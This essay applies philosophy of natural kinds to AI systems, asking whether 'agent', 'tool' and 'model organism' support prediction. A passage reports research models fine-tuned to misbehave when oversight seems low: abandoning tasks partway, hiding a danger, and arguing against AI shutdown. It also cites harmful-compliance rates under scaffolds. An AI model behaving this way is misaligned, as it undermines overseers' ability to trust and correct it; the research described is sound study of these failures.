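# Classifying AI systems as agents, tools or model organisms

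## What classification is for, and the three labels

Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, classify systems as agents, tools or model organisms. An *agent* selects actions to bring about a goal, while a *tool* produces results for a person to use and does not itself pursue an outcome in the world. A *model organism* is a model that researchers build or choose in order to study some behaviour in it and apply the findings to other models. People argue that agents are more dangerous than tools, and they test safety techniques on model organisms in the hope that the same techniques will work on commercial systems. Both practices assume that a system's label helps predict behaviour nobody has yet observed. Philosophers of science have long asked when a category can support such predictions.

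### Categories that support inference

A chemist who identifies a lump of metal as gold can expect it to dissolve in mercury at room temperature and withstand most acids, without testing for either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* explains that this inference works because all gold shares an atomic structure, which accounts for its colour, malleability and other properties. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives "round and green things" as a contrasting example. The category includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, but they have nothing else in common, so knowing that something belongs to it doesn't help predict its other properties.

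A *kind* is a category whose members people expect to share more than the feature that picked them out. A *natural kind* reflects how the world is organised, not only how people choose to group things. "Footwear under $100" is not a natural kind, because it reflects a shopper's budget. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) lists the criteria that philosophers have proposed. Members should share some natural properties, and the kind should permit induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. More contentiously, kinds should figure in laws of nature, have sharp boundaries, and nest inside one another as species nest inside a genus. A shared property is not enough to make a kind. White objects, an example from the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, are all white but do not form one. Philosophers also disagree about whether a kind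 is held together by one essential property or by a cluster of properties that tend to occur together.

The word "natural" does not rule out manufactured things. In *Natural Kinds*, Khalidi (2023) contrasts it with "arbitrary", so uranium-238 is a kind but the set of elements whose English names begin with "b" is not. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) reviews the dispute over whether any category of artefacts meets this standard. Even a category based on convention can support predictions, though. Marriage is a convention, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that in many societies unmarried men differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment. This matters for AI because nearly every category in use began as a convention.

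Past observations alone do not show which categories deserve trust. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is observed before some fixed date, say 2050, and is green, or if it is observed after that date and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet nobody expects emeralds first observed in 2051 to be blue. Unlike "grue", "green" is *projectible*, meaning that people can reasonably expect what they find in some members of the category to hold for the others.

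Goodman's own explanation was that "green" has a long record of successful use. W. V. Quine held that projectible terms pick out kinds, and that natural selection has shaped the human sense of similarity so that it tends to find them. Neither explanation gives much reassurance about labels for AI systems, because natural selection has not shaped anyone's sense of which neural networks resemble each other, and "agent" has only a short record as a description of language models. The labels therefore have to be justified case by case. According to Khalidi, nobody can compare a scientific category with the world directly, so people have to check whether it helps them predict, explain and control what they study.

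### Weights, scaffolds and fine-tuning

Classifying an AI system requires first saying what it consists of. A neural network is a set of simple, connected processing units. Its *weights* are the numbers, set by training, that determine how strongly one unit affects the next and so how the network responds to an input. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs less computing power, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter.

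A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To make it do anything else, developers wrap it in a *scaffold* (some call it a harness), the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. *SIA* (2026), a paper on systems that improve themselves, separates the model's weights from everything that stays fixed as code or text: the system prompt, which precedes every call to the model and frames the task; the code that reads the model's output for requests to open a file or run a program, and carries them out; and the code that extracts a final answer. A typical scaffold adds the result of each request to the model's next input and repeats the cycle until the task ends or time runs out.

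An everyday name can therefore refer to more than one thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues) distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Someone who asks whether "ChatGPT" is an agent has to decide whether they mean the model or the system.

### How people use the three labels

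Current definitions of an AI agent have goals in common but differ on much else. Bengio and colleagues describe agents as systems that developers design to pursue goals, which users often specify in everyday language, with far less human oversight than other systems need. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an agent as able to make plans to achieve goals, adapt over several steps when outcomes are uncertain, and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. That definition mixes properties of the system with a fact about its deployment, the level of oversight, so a company could take a system out of the category by having someone supervise each step, without changing its code. *SIA* defines a task-specific agent much more loosely, as a program that takes a task and produces an answer, which nearly fits a pocket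 calculator. A finding about "agents" under the narrow definition may not hold for everything that fits the loose one.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, brought the term "tool" into the safety debate in 2012 with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a research charity that expected advanced AI to maximise some goal of its own. He offered Google Maps as the alternative. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the user can follow, ignore or change by adjusting the settings. In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data at hand. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, whereas an agent executes the action. *Tool AI*, an entry on LessWrong, the community site where the critique appeared, uses the term in the same sense,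 as a system that people build to use and that has no goal-seeking behaviour of its own. Engineers also use "tools" to mean the software, such as a browser or calculator, that a scaffold lets a model call on. A system can have many tools of that sort and still be an agent.

The term "model organism" comes from biology, where researchers study fruit flies and mice partly to learn about other species. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, applied the idea to misalignment, a tendency to act against human intentions. It proposed "in vitro demonstrations" of the failures that might one day threaten humanity. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that future models might fail in other ways, but hoped that general lessons would still apply. The practice has since become common. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a 2024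 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues installed deceptive behaviours in language models and measured whether the behaviours persisted. Convenience is a large part of the appeal. Naturally occurring misalignment is hard to evaluate, so *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses small datasets to induce clear, controlled failures.

"Agent" and "tool" are competing labels, since both describe how a system works or how people use it. "Model organism" describes a role in research, so it can apply alongside either. Hubinger and colleagues suggested, among other set-ups, a model that can execute code and so might override its own reward function, the part of the training process that scores its behaviour. Such a model would be a model organism and, by most definitions, also an agent. Plenty of agents are not model organisms, though, and a model organism that only answers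 questions may not be an agent. Because the two categories overlap and neither contains the other, anyone who insists that natural kinds must nest has to conclude that at least one of them is not a natural kind. Pluralists can accept both. Biologists classify the same earthworm by its species and by its diet of decaying matter, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives groupings of this sort as examples that a pluralist would consider equally valid.

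### Five systems to classify

A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off. It has something like a target, and its actions bring the room closer to that target. Its mechanism is fully understood, so it is a good check on any definition of agency.

AlphaGo was a program by the company DeepMind for playing the board game Go, and its *policy network* was the component that selected a move for a given position. DeepMind first trained the network to predict the moves of human experts, on roughly 30 million positions. It reached an accuracy of 57.0%, according to *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025). The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training adjusted its weights according to who won. Its structure stayed the same, according to *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017). The resulting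 network beat the imitation-trained network in 80% of games. It also beat Pachi, a strong open-source program that searches through possible continuations, in 85% of games. The policy network did no searching. It evaluated the position once and played the move with the highest probability, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022). An observer who saw only the games would probably credit the network with planning, even though its code is a function from positions to moves.

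The third example is a language model that answers questions in a chat window, and the fourth is a model with the same weights inside a scaffold that writes and runs code. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tested systems of the fourth kind. It gave each system a small language model and ten hours on one high-end processor to train that model to score as high as possible on a target benchmark. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code scaffold wrote, debugged and ran programs and downloaded data from the internet. The weights could be the same in such a run as in a conversation about how to train a model.

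*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that findings about a chat model mostly do not hold for the same model in a scaffold. A question about a hypothetical dilemma tends to spell out what is morally at stake, which real deployment does not, and models respond differently to a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats their safeguards) than to a question about how they would respond to one. The measurements are more mixed. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same safety benchmarks directly and through three scaffolds, in 60,112 scored evaluations. Two scaffolds changed the pooled score by less than two percentage points. The third, which splits a question into parts for separate calls, lowered it by 7.3 points, at least partly because it dropped the multiple-choice options from the parts, which changed the question itself. The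 averages also hid opposite changes in individual models. On identical items that test for sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), the third scaffold lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8.

These benchmarks score answers to questions, so they give little evidence about what a model does once it can act. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) comes closer to measuring this by testing models in scaffolds built for scientific work. GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of direct harmful requests on its own, 20% inside one scaffold and 24% inside another. Other combinations of model and scaffold showed no increase, or a decrease. Shared weights and the mere presence of a scaffold are therefore both unreliable predictors of compliance with harmful requests.

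The last example is a model that researchers have fine-tuned to misbehave in response to a trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five of them, all LoRA adapters for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Each has one fault that appears only when the system prompt signals low oversight. One completes 25 to 60% of a list of tasks and stops. Another doesn't mention a danger that the user's question reveals, and a third argues against shutting down an AI system and presents its arguments as practical concerns. For each faulty model, the experimenters trained a control on the same user prompts with well-behaved answers, to separate the effects of the fault from those of fine-tuning. It remains open whether the model that argues against shutdown has anything like a goal of survival or only a habit of producing such text under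 a certain prompt, and calling it a model organism does not settle this.

For each of the five systems, we can ask what makes it a member of a category and what we can infer from its membership. An answer to one question can make the other trivial. If "intelligence" means only whatever an IQ test measures, it makes no sense to ask whether the test measures intelligence correctly, and a high score implies nothing beyond itself. Defining "agent" as whatever passes a certain test would create the same problem, unless the systems that pass turn out to share something else. One question can also be easy to answer when the other is hard. People who know exactly what a thermostat will do can still disagree about whether it is an agent. The trigger model is clearly a model organism, because its makers built it to be one, but it is hard to say what it reveals about any other model.

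## Defining a kind by one essential property

Essentialism holds that things belong to a kind because they share a single underlying property or structure, the kind's *essence*. An essence must be necessary (every member has it), sufficient (nothing else has it) and explanatory (it causes the other features members share). The explanatory requirement matters most for prediction. Humans may be the only featherless bipeds, but lacking feathers and walking on two legs explain very little else about them, so this combination is a poor candidate for the human essence.

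### Essences in chemistry and biology

Chemical elements are the standard example. A hydrogen atom has one proton and one electron, and this structure determines which bonds it can form. These bonds help explain why hydrogen gas is colourless, has no smell and burns easily. A chemist who knows only that a flask contains hydrogen can predict that it will react with fluorine at room temperature.

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam revived essentialism in the 1970s with arguments about the meaning of words. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid that looks and tastes like water has the composition XYZ instead of H2O. Its inhabitants call the liquid "water", but Putnam argued that they are talking about a different substance. On this view, scientists discover essences, and they may find that the familiar description of a kind was wrong. If "agent" worked like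 "water", two systems could behave identically even though only one was an agent.

Elements also have sharp boundaries. An atom has a whole number of protons, so nothing lies between hydrogen, which has one, and helium, which has two. The philosopher Brian Ellis took this as evidence that the world itself is divided into essential kinds. He argued that if one kind shaded gradually into another, people would have to decide where to draw the line.

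Even chemical kinds can be hard to define by one essential property. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that liquid water contains several kinds of ion as well as H2O molecules, and that its familiar properties come from the constantly changing interactions among them. A single H2O molecule has none of those properties. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 have the same number of protons but differ in mass and radioactivity, so it makes sense to treat them as one kind when studying chemical reactions and as two when studying radioactive decay.

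Biological species are the standard case where essentialism fails. Mutation, recombination and random drift can change any trait the members of a species share, so biologists don't expect to find a trait that every member has and no other organism has. Some essentialists suggest that shared ancestry could be the essence. Descent from a common ancestor might well be necessary and sufficient for being a dog, but it explains too little. For example, it doesn't explain why Siberian huskies have a double coat suited to cold while border collies cope well with heat. Other essentialists, including Ellis, accept that species have no essence and limit natural kinds to physics and perhaps chemistry. AI systems look more like species than like elements in this respect, since developers can change almost any feature of a design.

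### Essences that consist in what a thing does

A kind's essential property can be a function rather than a physical structure. Jaguars, rattlesnakes and storks are all predators because of what they do, and a sharp stone and a steel blade can both serve as knives. Philosophers call such categories *functional kinds*, and call a functional kind *multiply realisable* when very different things can perform the same function.

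The only serious candidate for an essential property of AI agents is a functional one. The same weights can run in a chat window or in a scaffold that writes and runs code, and many people would call only the second system an agent. The network's structure cannot explain that difference, because it is the same in both systems. An essentialist could count the scaffold as part of the structure, but two coding systems can have scaffolds with no code in common and networks with different designs. An animal has no scaffold, so if all of these are agents, the property they share must be something they do.

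A kind defined by its function may group things that have little else in common, as "pain" might if humans, squids and snakes feel it through quite different nervous systems. Defenders of functional kinds reply that performing a function can require things to share other properties. Anything that cuts, for example, needs a hard edge. Anyone who defines agents by an essential function therefore has to explain why performing it would make systems similar in other ways.

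### Modelling the outcomes of one's own actions

Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, argues that the essence of agency is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. Such a model represents what would happen if the system took some action, including actions it never takes. For example, a chess player uses one when she considers a sacrifice, sees that it would lose and plays another move. Davoody Beni calls this ability "super-explanatory", draws on computational neuroscience to support it, and intends the definition to cover both natural and artificial agents. *Discovering Agents*, a paper on AI safety, gives a related criterion: agents would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. This criterion concerns how a system would respond to a change, whereas Davoody Beni's concerns what the system can represent.

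An ordinary thermostat does not meet Davoody Beni's criterion because it does not represent how cold the room would get if the heating stayed off. AlphaGo's policy network chose each move from a single evaluation of the position, so the procedure did not calculate the consequences of alternative moves. Training might still have produced a representation of those consequences in the network's weights, but one cannot tell from the code alone whether it did.

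A chat model can say what would happen if someone deleted a system file, but that doesn't show that it models the effects of its own replies before giving them. The evidence is better when the same weights run in a coding scaffold, which can make the comparison of outcomes explicit. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes Tree of Thought, a technique in which a language model writes out several plans and evaluates each one. Such a scaffold either creates an agent or reveals an ability that the weights already had.

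The model that researchers fine-tuned to argue against shutting down an AI system is as hard to classify as the chat model. To meet the criterion, it would have to represent how different arguments might affect the reader, not just reproduce patterns of persuasive writing learned in training.

### Three conditions drawn from living systems

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) set a much more demanding standard. They objected that existing definitions of agents rely on words such as "action" and "goal" without explaining them. Most of the definitions shared the idea that an agent is a system "doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms", and Barandiaran and colleagues turned this idea into three conditions.

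The *individuality* condition requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every system needed an observer to mark its boundary, each observer would need another, without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it produces its own membrane and the chemical network inside it.

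*Interactional asymmetry* requires the system to be the source of its activity. Barandiaran and colleagues considered measuring this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence do no better, since someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in much the same way once they are in the air. Their solution was to look at who changes the terms of the interaction. They write S for the state of the system, E for the state of the environment, and Q for the conditions that govern how the two affect each other:

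dS/dt = F(S, E), dE/dt = G(S, E), Δp = H(S)

The equations for S and E are symmetrical, and both depend on Q. The equation for p breaks the symmetry. The term p is a part of Q that the system can alter, and H gives the change that the system's own state causes over a limited time. The diver uses their muscles to go from solid ground into free fall, while the person who slips does not cause that change themselves.

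*Normativity* requires the system to regulate its activity by a standard of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. Planets do not meet this condition, because they cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their tremors, but the tremors serve no norm, so they are not actions. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets one of the kitten's needs, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions, because it sustains itself, controls its own movement and needs the sugar to survive.

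Barandiaran and colleagues trace all three properties to a single form of organisation, so their definition still rests on one essential property. On their account, an agent is a network of processes that depend on one another and would run down in isolation, and it adjusts its exchanges with the environment in ways that help keep the network going. Being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary, because a self-sustaining network of habits might also qualify.

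Barandiaran and Almendros apply the conditions to language models and conclude that they are not agents. A model doesn't meet the individuality condition because people build and maintain it. It doesn't meet the normativity condition because training minimises an error that developers define, and nothing is at stake for the model if it does badly. The authors add that a model doesn't recognise its mistakes unless someone prompts it to. They also note that developers now build self-evaluation into reasoning models, which weakens this evidence but not the argument that developers set the standard. A model partly meets the asymmetry condition. It responds passively to a prompt, but its output becomes new input, and memory, planning and tools increase its influence over what happens next. A coding scaffold therefore makes a model more like an agent, but the model still fails the other two conditions.

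The thermostat and AlphaGo's policy network fail because a person chooses the thermostat's temperature and DeepMind chose winning at Go as the network's target. The model that argues against shutdown also fails, although resisting shutdown looks like self-maintenance. Researchers installed the tendency, and the arguments keep the model running only if someone acts on them. A system that earned money and used it to rent the computers it ran on would be a harder case, because its activity would help sustain the processes it consists of.

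These conditions are also difficult to measure. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) tried to define agents mathematically in simple simulated worlds. Biehl treated an entity as a pattern in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. Soap bubbles meet this condition, so it does not distinguish agents from other entities. Biehl also defined action and perception but not the pursuit of goals. The worked examples have only two variables, because the calculation is not feasible for large systems without major approximations.

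### A necessary condition that people can measure

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, aim for something easier to measure and claim less for it. They look at how a system's response to its input changes over time. A Class I system reacts without memory. A Class II system has an internal state, so earlier inputs affect its response, but it always follows the same rule. In a Class III system the rule itself changes as a result of the system's own activity:

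R(t) = T(t)[I(t)] + noise, T(t+1) = G(T(t), R(t))

I is the input, R is the response, and T is the rule that turns the input into the response. G updates T after each response. Kagan and colleagues argue that only Class III systems can be agents, but that being in Class III is not enough to make a system an agent.

They illustrated the classes with three simulated devices: a thermostatic switch, a memristor (a component whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it), and a memristor with extra feedback that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity. They fed each device a signal whose frequency rose from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and estimated the strength of its response in overlapping four-second windows. The switch's response stayed constant, but the switch turned on and off on a fixed schedule whatever the input, so it was not a realistic thermostat. The plain memristor's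 response levelled off after an initial adjustment, while the adaptive memristor's became much stronger as the frequency rose. The condition is therefore easy to meet, since a single self-adjusting circuit component can meet it.

Kagan and colleagues do not classify language models, and it is unclear which class in their framework fits them. A deployed model's weights are fixed, so it applies the same function to any text it receives, which suggests Class II. But its earlier output changes how it responds to later messages. Kagan and colleagues put recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, in Class III, although their weights can also be fixed after training. By the same reasoning, a chat model might belong in Class III. AlphaGo's policy network fit Class III only during training, when the results of its games changed its weights.

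The table compares the classifications of the five systems. Kagan and colleagues classify the thermostat, and Barandiaran and Almendros discuss language models with and without scaffolds. The other entries come from applying the definitions.

| System | Models outcomes of its possible actions | Meets all three conditions from living systems | Changes its own processing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No |
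| AlphaGo's policy network | Not explicitly | No | Only in training |
| Chat model | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Same weights in a coding scaffold | Yes, if it compares plans | No, but closer on asymmetry | Unclear, unless it rewrites its own code |
| Model fine-tuned to misbehave | Unclear | No | Unclear |

### Objections to a single essence

Ellis's demand for sharp boundaries is hard for any of these accounts to meet. A system can model outcomes one step ahead or fifty, well or badly. Kagan and colleagues mention that modern thermostats use a control formula to predict temperature, which puts them between a simple switch and a planner. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that normativity can be stronger or weaker. Even the three seemingly discrete information-processing classes can be separated by a difference of degree. The adaptive memristor has a setting for how quickly it adjusts itself.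 At zero its rule is fixed, and at any higher value it belongs to Class III, even if the adjustment is too slow to notice.

An essentialist can answer that some continuous scales have real thresholds. Water warms gradually but boils at a definite temperature for a given pressure. If systems began to behave in markedly new ways once their models of outcomes reached a certain quality, that level would be a natural boundary. Finding it would take experiments, not just a definition. The alternative is to allow degrees of agency, perhaps along several dimensions, and give up the sharp boundaries that made chemical elements an attractive model.

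A system may also have the essential property without using it. A coding system that can compare plans may follow a script during a particular run. Kagan and colleagues reply that agency is a capacity, and that behaviour is only its expression. Hydrogen, for example, is flammable even when nobody has lit it. This reply is sound, but it weakens the predictions that the label supports. Knowing that a system can consider the consequences of deleting a file does not tell us whether it did so before deleting one. Barandiaran and colleagues avoid the problem by classifying a system relative to a particular interaction. On their account, a kitten is not an agent while its mother warms it, but may be one a minute later when it chases a string. Their label describes what is happening now, so it is less useful for predicting what the system will do next.

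Davoody Beni's criterion, the ability to model the outcomes of one's own actions, does not explain skill at Go. The search program Pachi lost most of its games to AlphaGo's policy network, although it models the outcomes of its moves more plainly than the network did. An observer watching the games could easily have picked the wrong program as the agent. Google Maps calculates the outcomes of possible routes, but the driver takes them. Davoody Beni's definition can exclude it because the outcomes must follow from the system's *own* actions. But the definition then depends on a prior account of what counts as a system's own action, which is the kind of gap that Barandiaran and colleagues found in earlier definitions.

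Davoody Beni's account is still defensible, because an essence explains other properties only in combination with circumstances. Even hydrogen's structure does not determine whether a particular flask of it explodes. Modelling outcomes could explain why a system takes another route when its usual one is blocked, even one it has never tried. It does much less to explain which goal the system pursues or how long it will persist, and people worried about dangerous agents want to know both.

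The conditions from living systems have the opposite fault, because they exclude every current AI system. They put a coding system that can delete a company's database in the same category as a thermostat. Barandiaran and Almendros would not accept that this makes the definition wrong. Science sometimes overturns everyday classifications, as it did when biologists stopped counting whales as fish. They also call language models automata, which perform tasks without having purposes, and warn against dismissing the risks of such systems just because they are not agents. This is a good defence of the definition as an account of living agency, but it also means that a safety researcher cannot use the definition to decide which automata to worry about. Whether a system counts as an agent depends on where its norms come from, so a language model could become far better at pursuing the goals people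 give it and still not count as one.

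## Defining a kind by a cluster of properties

From the late 1980s, the philosopher Richard Boyd described many scientific kinds as *homeostatic property clusters*. Members of such a kind tend to share a set of properties, though any one member may lack some of them. A cause, which Boyd called a homeostatic mechanism, makes the properties occur together. The kind has fuzzy boundaries because nothing fixes how many of the properties a thing needs to be a member. Boyd wanted to explain how species and other categories without an essence can support predictions. A vet, for example, can predict where an unfamiliar dog's liver is and roughly how long the dog will live.

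Boyd's main example was biological species. *Natural Kindness* (Slater, 2015) quotes Boyd's list of mechanisms: members of a species exchange genes with one another and seldom with outsiders, they face similar selection pressures, and they inherit limits on how their bodies can develop. A dog that loses a leg is still a dog, and its puppies will have four legs.

Earlier philosophers had suggested that a word could be associated with a loose cluster of descriptions. Boyd also required that causes, and not only the word's meaning, hold the cluster together. An example from Christopher Peacocke shows a reason for this requirement. Suppose a roulette wheel lands on red fifty times in a row. Anyone who knows the wheel is fair has no reason to bet on red for the next spin, because nothing explains the run. Similarly, if autonomy and planning merely happened to occur together in the first fifty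 AI systems examined, that would be no reason to expect them together in the fifty-first.

### Stability, causal networks and pathways

Slater argues that a mechanism is neither sufficient nor necessary to make a category projectible. He illustrates the first point with the thermostat in his guest room. It keeps the temperature steady only while it has power, so explaining a comfortable night also requires explaining why the thermostat stayed on. A robot that switches it back on after each failure could fail too. To show that a mechanism isn't necessary, Slater cites two species of fruit fly in the genus *Drosophila* that look almost identical but do not interbreed, so gene exchange cannot be what keeps them alike. Their resemblance may persist largely because nothing has disturbed it.

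Slater therefore asks only that the cluster be stable, whatever the reason. The stability he has in mind is "cliquish". If five friends always go about together, someone who sees three of them at the mall can expect to find the other two there. For a cluster [F] of several properties, with smaller groups of those properties written [F₁], [F₂] and so on, the condition is:

□(([F₁]x ⇒ [F]x) ∧ ([F₂]x ⇒ [F]x) ∧ …)

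The arrow means "makes probable", so having some of the properties makes it likely that x has the cluster. The box means that these connections are robust, meaning they would still hold if various circumstances had been different. How robust they must be depends on the science that uses the category.

Defining a kind by a cluster of properties doesn't require its members to keep those properties for long. This suits AI systems, because a developer can move a set of weights from a coding scaffold to a chat window in seconds and remove several agent-like properties at once. Agents could still be a kind, provided these properties tend to appear and disappear together.

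Khalidi keeps Boyd's emphasis on causes but doesn't insist on a single mechanism. In humans, chromosomes largely determine whether an embryo becomes male or female, while in many reptiles incubation temperature does. An account that sorted kinds by mechanism would have to split "female" into several kinds, although the category supports inferences across all these animals. Khalidi describes kinds as nodes in causal networks. A node is a property, or a small set of properties, that causes many others, and the same network recurs across cases. On this account, a researcher could place two AI systems in the same kind even if one owed its planning to training and the other to its scaffold, as long as planning had the same effects in both.

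*Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems* (Serpico and Guala, 2025) defines kinds by how things develop. ("Homeorhetic" comes from the Greek for "similar flow".) It compares development to a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys. At a fork, a small push can decide which valley the ball enters, but changing course becomes hard further down. Members of a kind are in the same valley, even if they currently share few properties. Two cells just past a fork may look alike although one is developing into a tumour, so grouping them by resemblance would give the wrong prediction for one of them.

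This account helps predict how a system will develop, whereas Boyd's helps predict what other properties it has now. Two copies of a half-trained language model would belong to different kinds if one were then trained on long coding tasks and the other on answering questions, and the difference became hard to undo. But removing a LoRA adapter restores the original model exactly, so the model fine-tuned to argue against shutdown has not, strictly speaking, entered a new valley. Serpico and Guala allow for partly reversible pathways, but the easier a change is to reverse, the less a system's history predicts about its future.

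### Choosing the properties

A researcher could use these accounts to test whether "agent" names a kind of AI system. The researcher would list the properties that supposedly go together, measure whether they co-occur across many systems, propose a cause that could explain the pattern, and then alter some systems to see whether the properties stay together.

Researchers already disagree about which properties make a system an agent. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) compares two papers from the same AI conference. One used "agents" for a hierarchy of language models that makes medical decisions, and the other used it for programs that learn games such as hide and seek by trial and error. Bent argues that test suites for agents measure different things as a result, and that policymakers may adopt a definition that researchers have abandoned.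 The computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings had already warned in 1995 that "agent" could become a "noise term".

Bent proposes that an agent must measurably change its environment, pursue adaptable goals through plans of several steps, and keep track of its surroundings across interactions. Systems that meet these requirements can then vary along five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning, autonomy, goal complexity and coherence over time. The scheme is a compromise between a cluster account and essentialism, because its three requirements are necessary conditions. Bent's exclusion of fixed optimisation targets is also awkward, because it seems to rule out AlphaGo, which always tries to win at Go. A pure cluster account would treat the lack of adaptable goals as one missing property among several.

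Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, required only that an agent have some goal and some influence on an environment. They compared seven definitions published between 1995 and 2024 and drew out four dimensions, each with six levels. *Autonomy* is the ability to act without outside direction, and *efficacy* is the ability to perceive and affect an environment. *Goal complexity* is how much a system must plan and balance subgoals, and *generality* is the range of tasks it can handle.

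| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | Only observes | No goal | No task |
| 1 | Does one task by itself | Minor impact in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One task |
| 2 | Does several tasks while a person stays ready to take over | Minor impact through people, or intermediate impact in a simulation | One goal that takes a complex series of actions | A set of closely related tasks |
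| 3 | Does most tasks but needs input on critical decisions | Minor physical impact, intermediate impact through people, or full control of a simulation | Splits a goal into subgoals | Several different domains |
| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances | Intermediate physical impact, or comprehensive impact through people | Balances and orders many subgoals | Most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Comprehensive physical impact | Creates its own goals and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

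The efficacy scale combines how much a system can change with where it can do so. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call it a starting point that needs refinement, and its rating of a thermostat illustrates the problem. A thermostat has a minor impact on a physical environment without human help, which puts it at level 3, the same level they give Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools and one level above ChatGPT-3.5. The thermostat would score about 1 on the other dimensions, so its overall profile would still be very different from Claude's.

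### Measuring whether they co-occur

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine the four scores into an "agentic profile" and give four examples.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo chooses its moves without supervision, but it can only play Go and affects nothing outside the game. ChatGPT-3.5 handles translation, advice and code, but a person must start each task and check the result. Across the four systems, efficacy and goal complexity rise together, with a correlation of 0.94. Autonomy and generality have a correlation of −0.43, so the more autonomous systems tend to be narrower. Four systems chosen to illustrate contrasts can't establish either pattern, but they show that a system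 can score high on one dimension and low on another.

The same dimensions recur in definitions of "agent", but given Boyd's distinction between causes and meanings, this is not evidence that they occur together in systems. Definitions can also create a correlation that doesn't reflect how systems work. A rater who sees a program carry out a long series of actions might give it a high score for both autonomy and goal complexity, and so count one observation twice. Assigning each dimension to a different rater would reduce this problem.

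*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) developed a typology with eight dimensions, each running from "non-agentic" to "general intelligence", and checked it against a larger sample of real systems. OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI system that searches for and summarises information, collected 43 AI systems, placed each one in the typology and suggested revisions. This was a reasonable way to find gaps in the categories, but the sample would be a poor basis for measuring how often the properties occur together. To be included, a system had to show at least one of interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and behaviour guided by goals. The sample therefore leaves out systems with none of these properties, which a cluster account most needs for comparison. Any included system that lacked three of the properties must also have had the fourth, which makes the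 properties look less closely linked than they are.

### What could hold the cluster together

Reinforcement learning on long tasks may explain why some properties of agents occur together. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, and training makes those that led to a reward more likely. If the reward comes only at the end of a task with hundreds of steps, a system does better when it plans, keeps track of its progress, recovers from mistakes and carries on without asking for help. This training should therefore raise autonomy and goal complexity together, but there is less reason to expect it to raise generality. AlphaGo learned partly through reinforcement learning, in games that can last hundreds of moves, and still got the lowest generality score of the four systems Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assessed.

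Scaffolds could also connect the properties. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, advanced reasoning can raise both autonomy and goal complexity, and memory raises goal complexity by letting a system carry out long-term plans. Access to tools raises efficacy. A developer who adds all of these at once will move a system up on three dimensions. But a developer could also give a model a long memory and no tools, so scaffolds would explain a cluster only if developers had a reason to keep combining the same parts.

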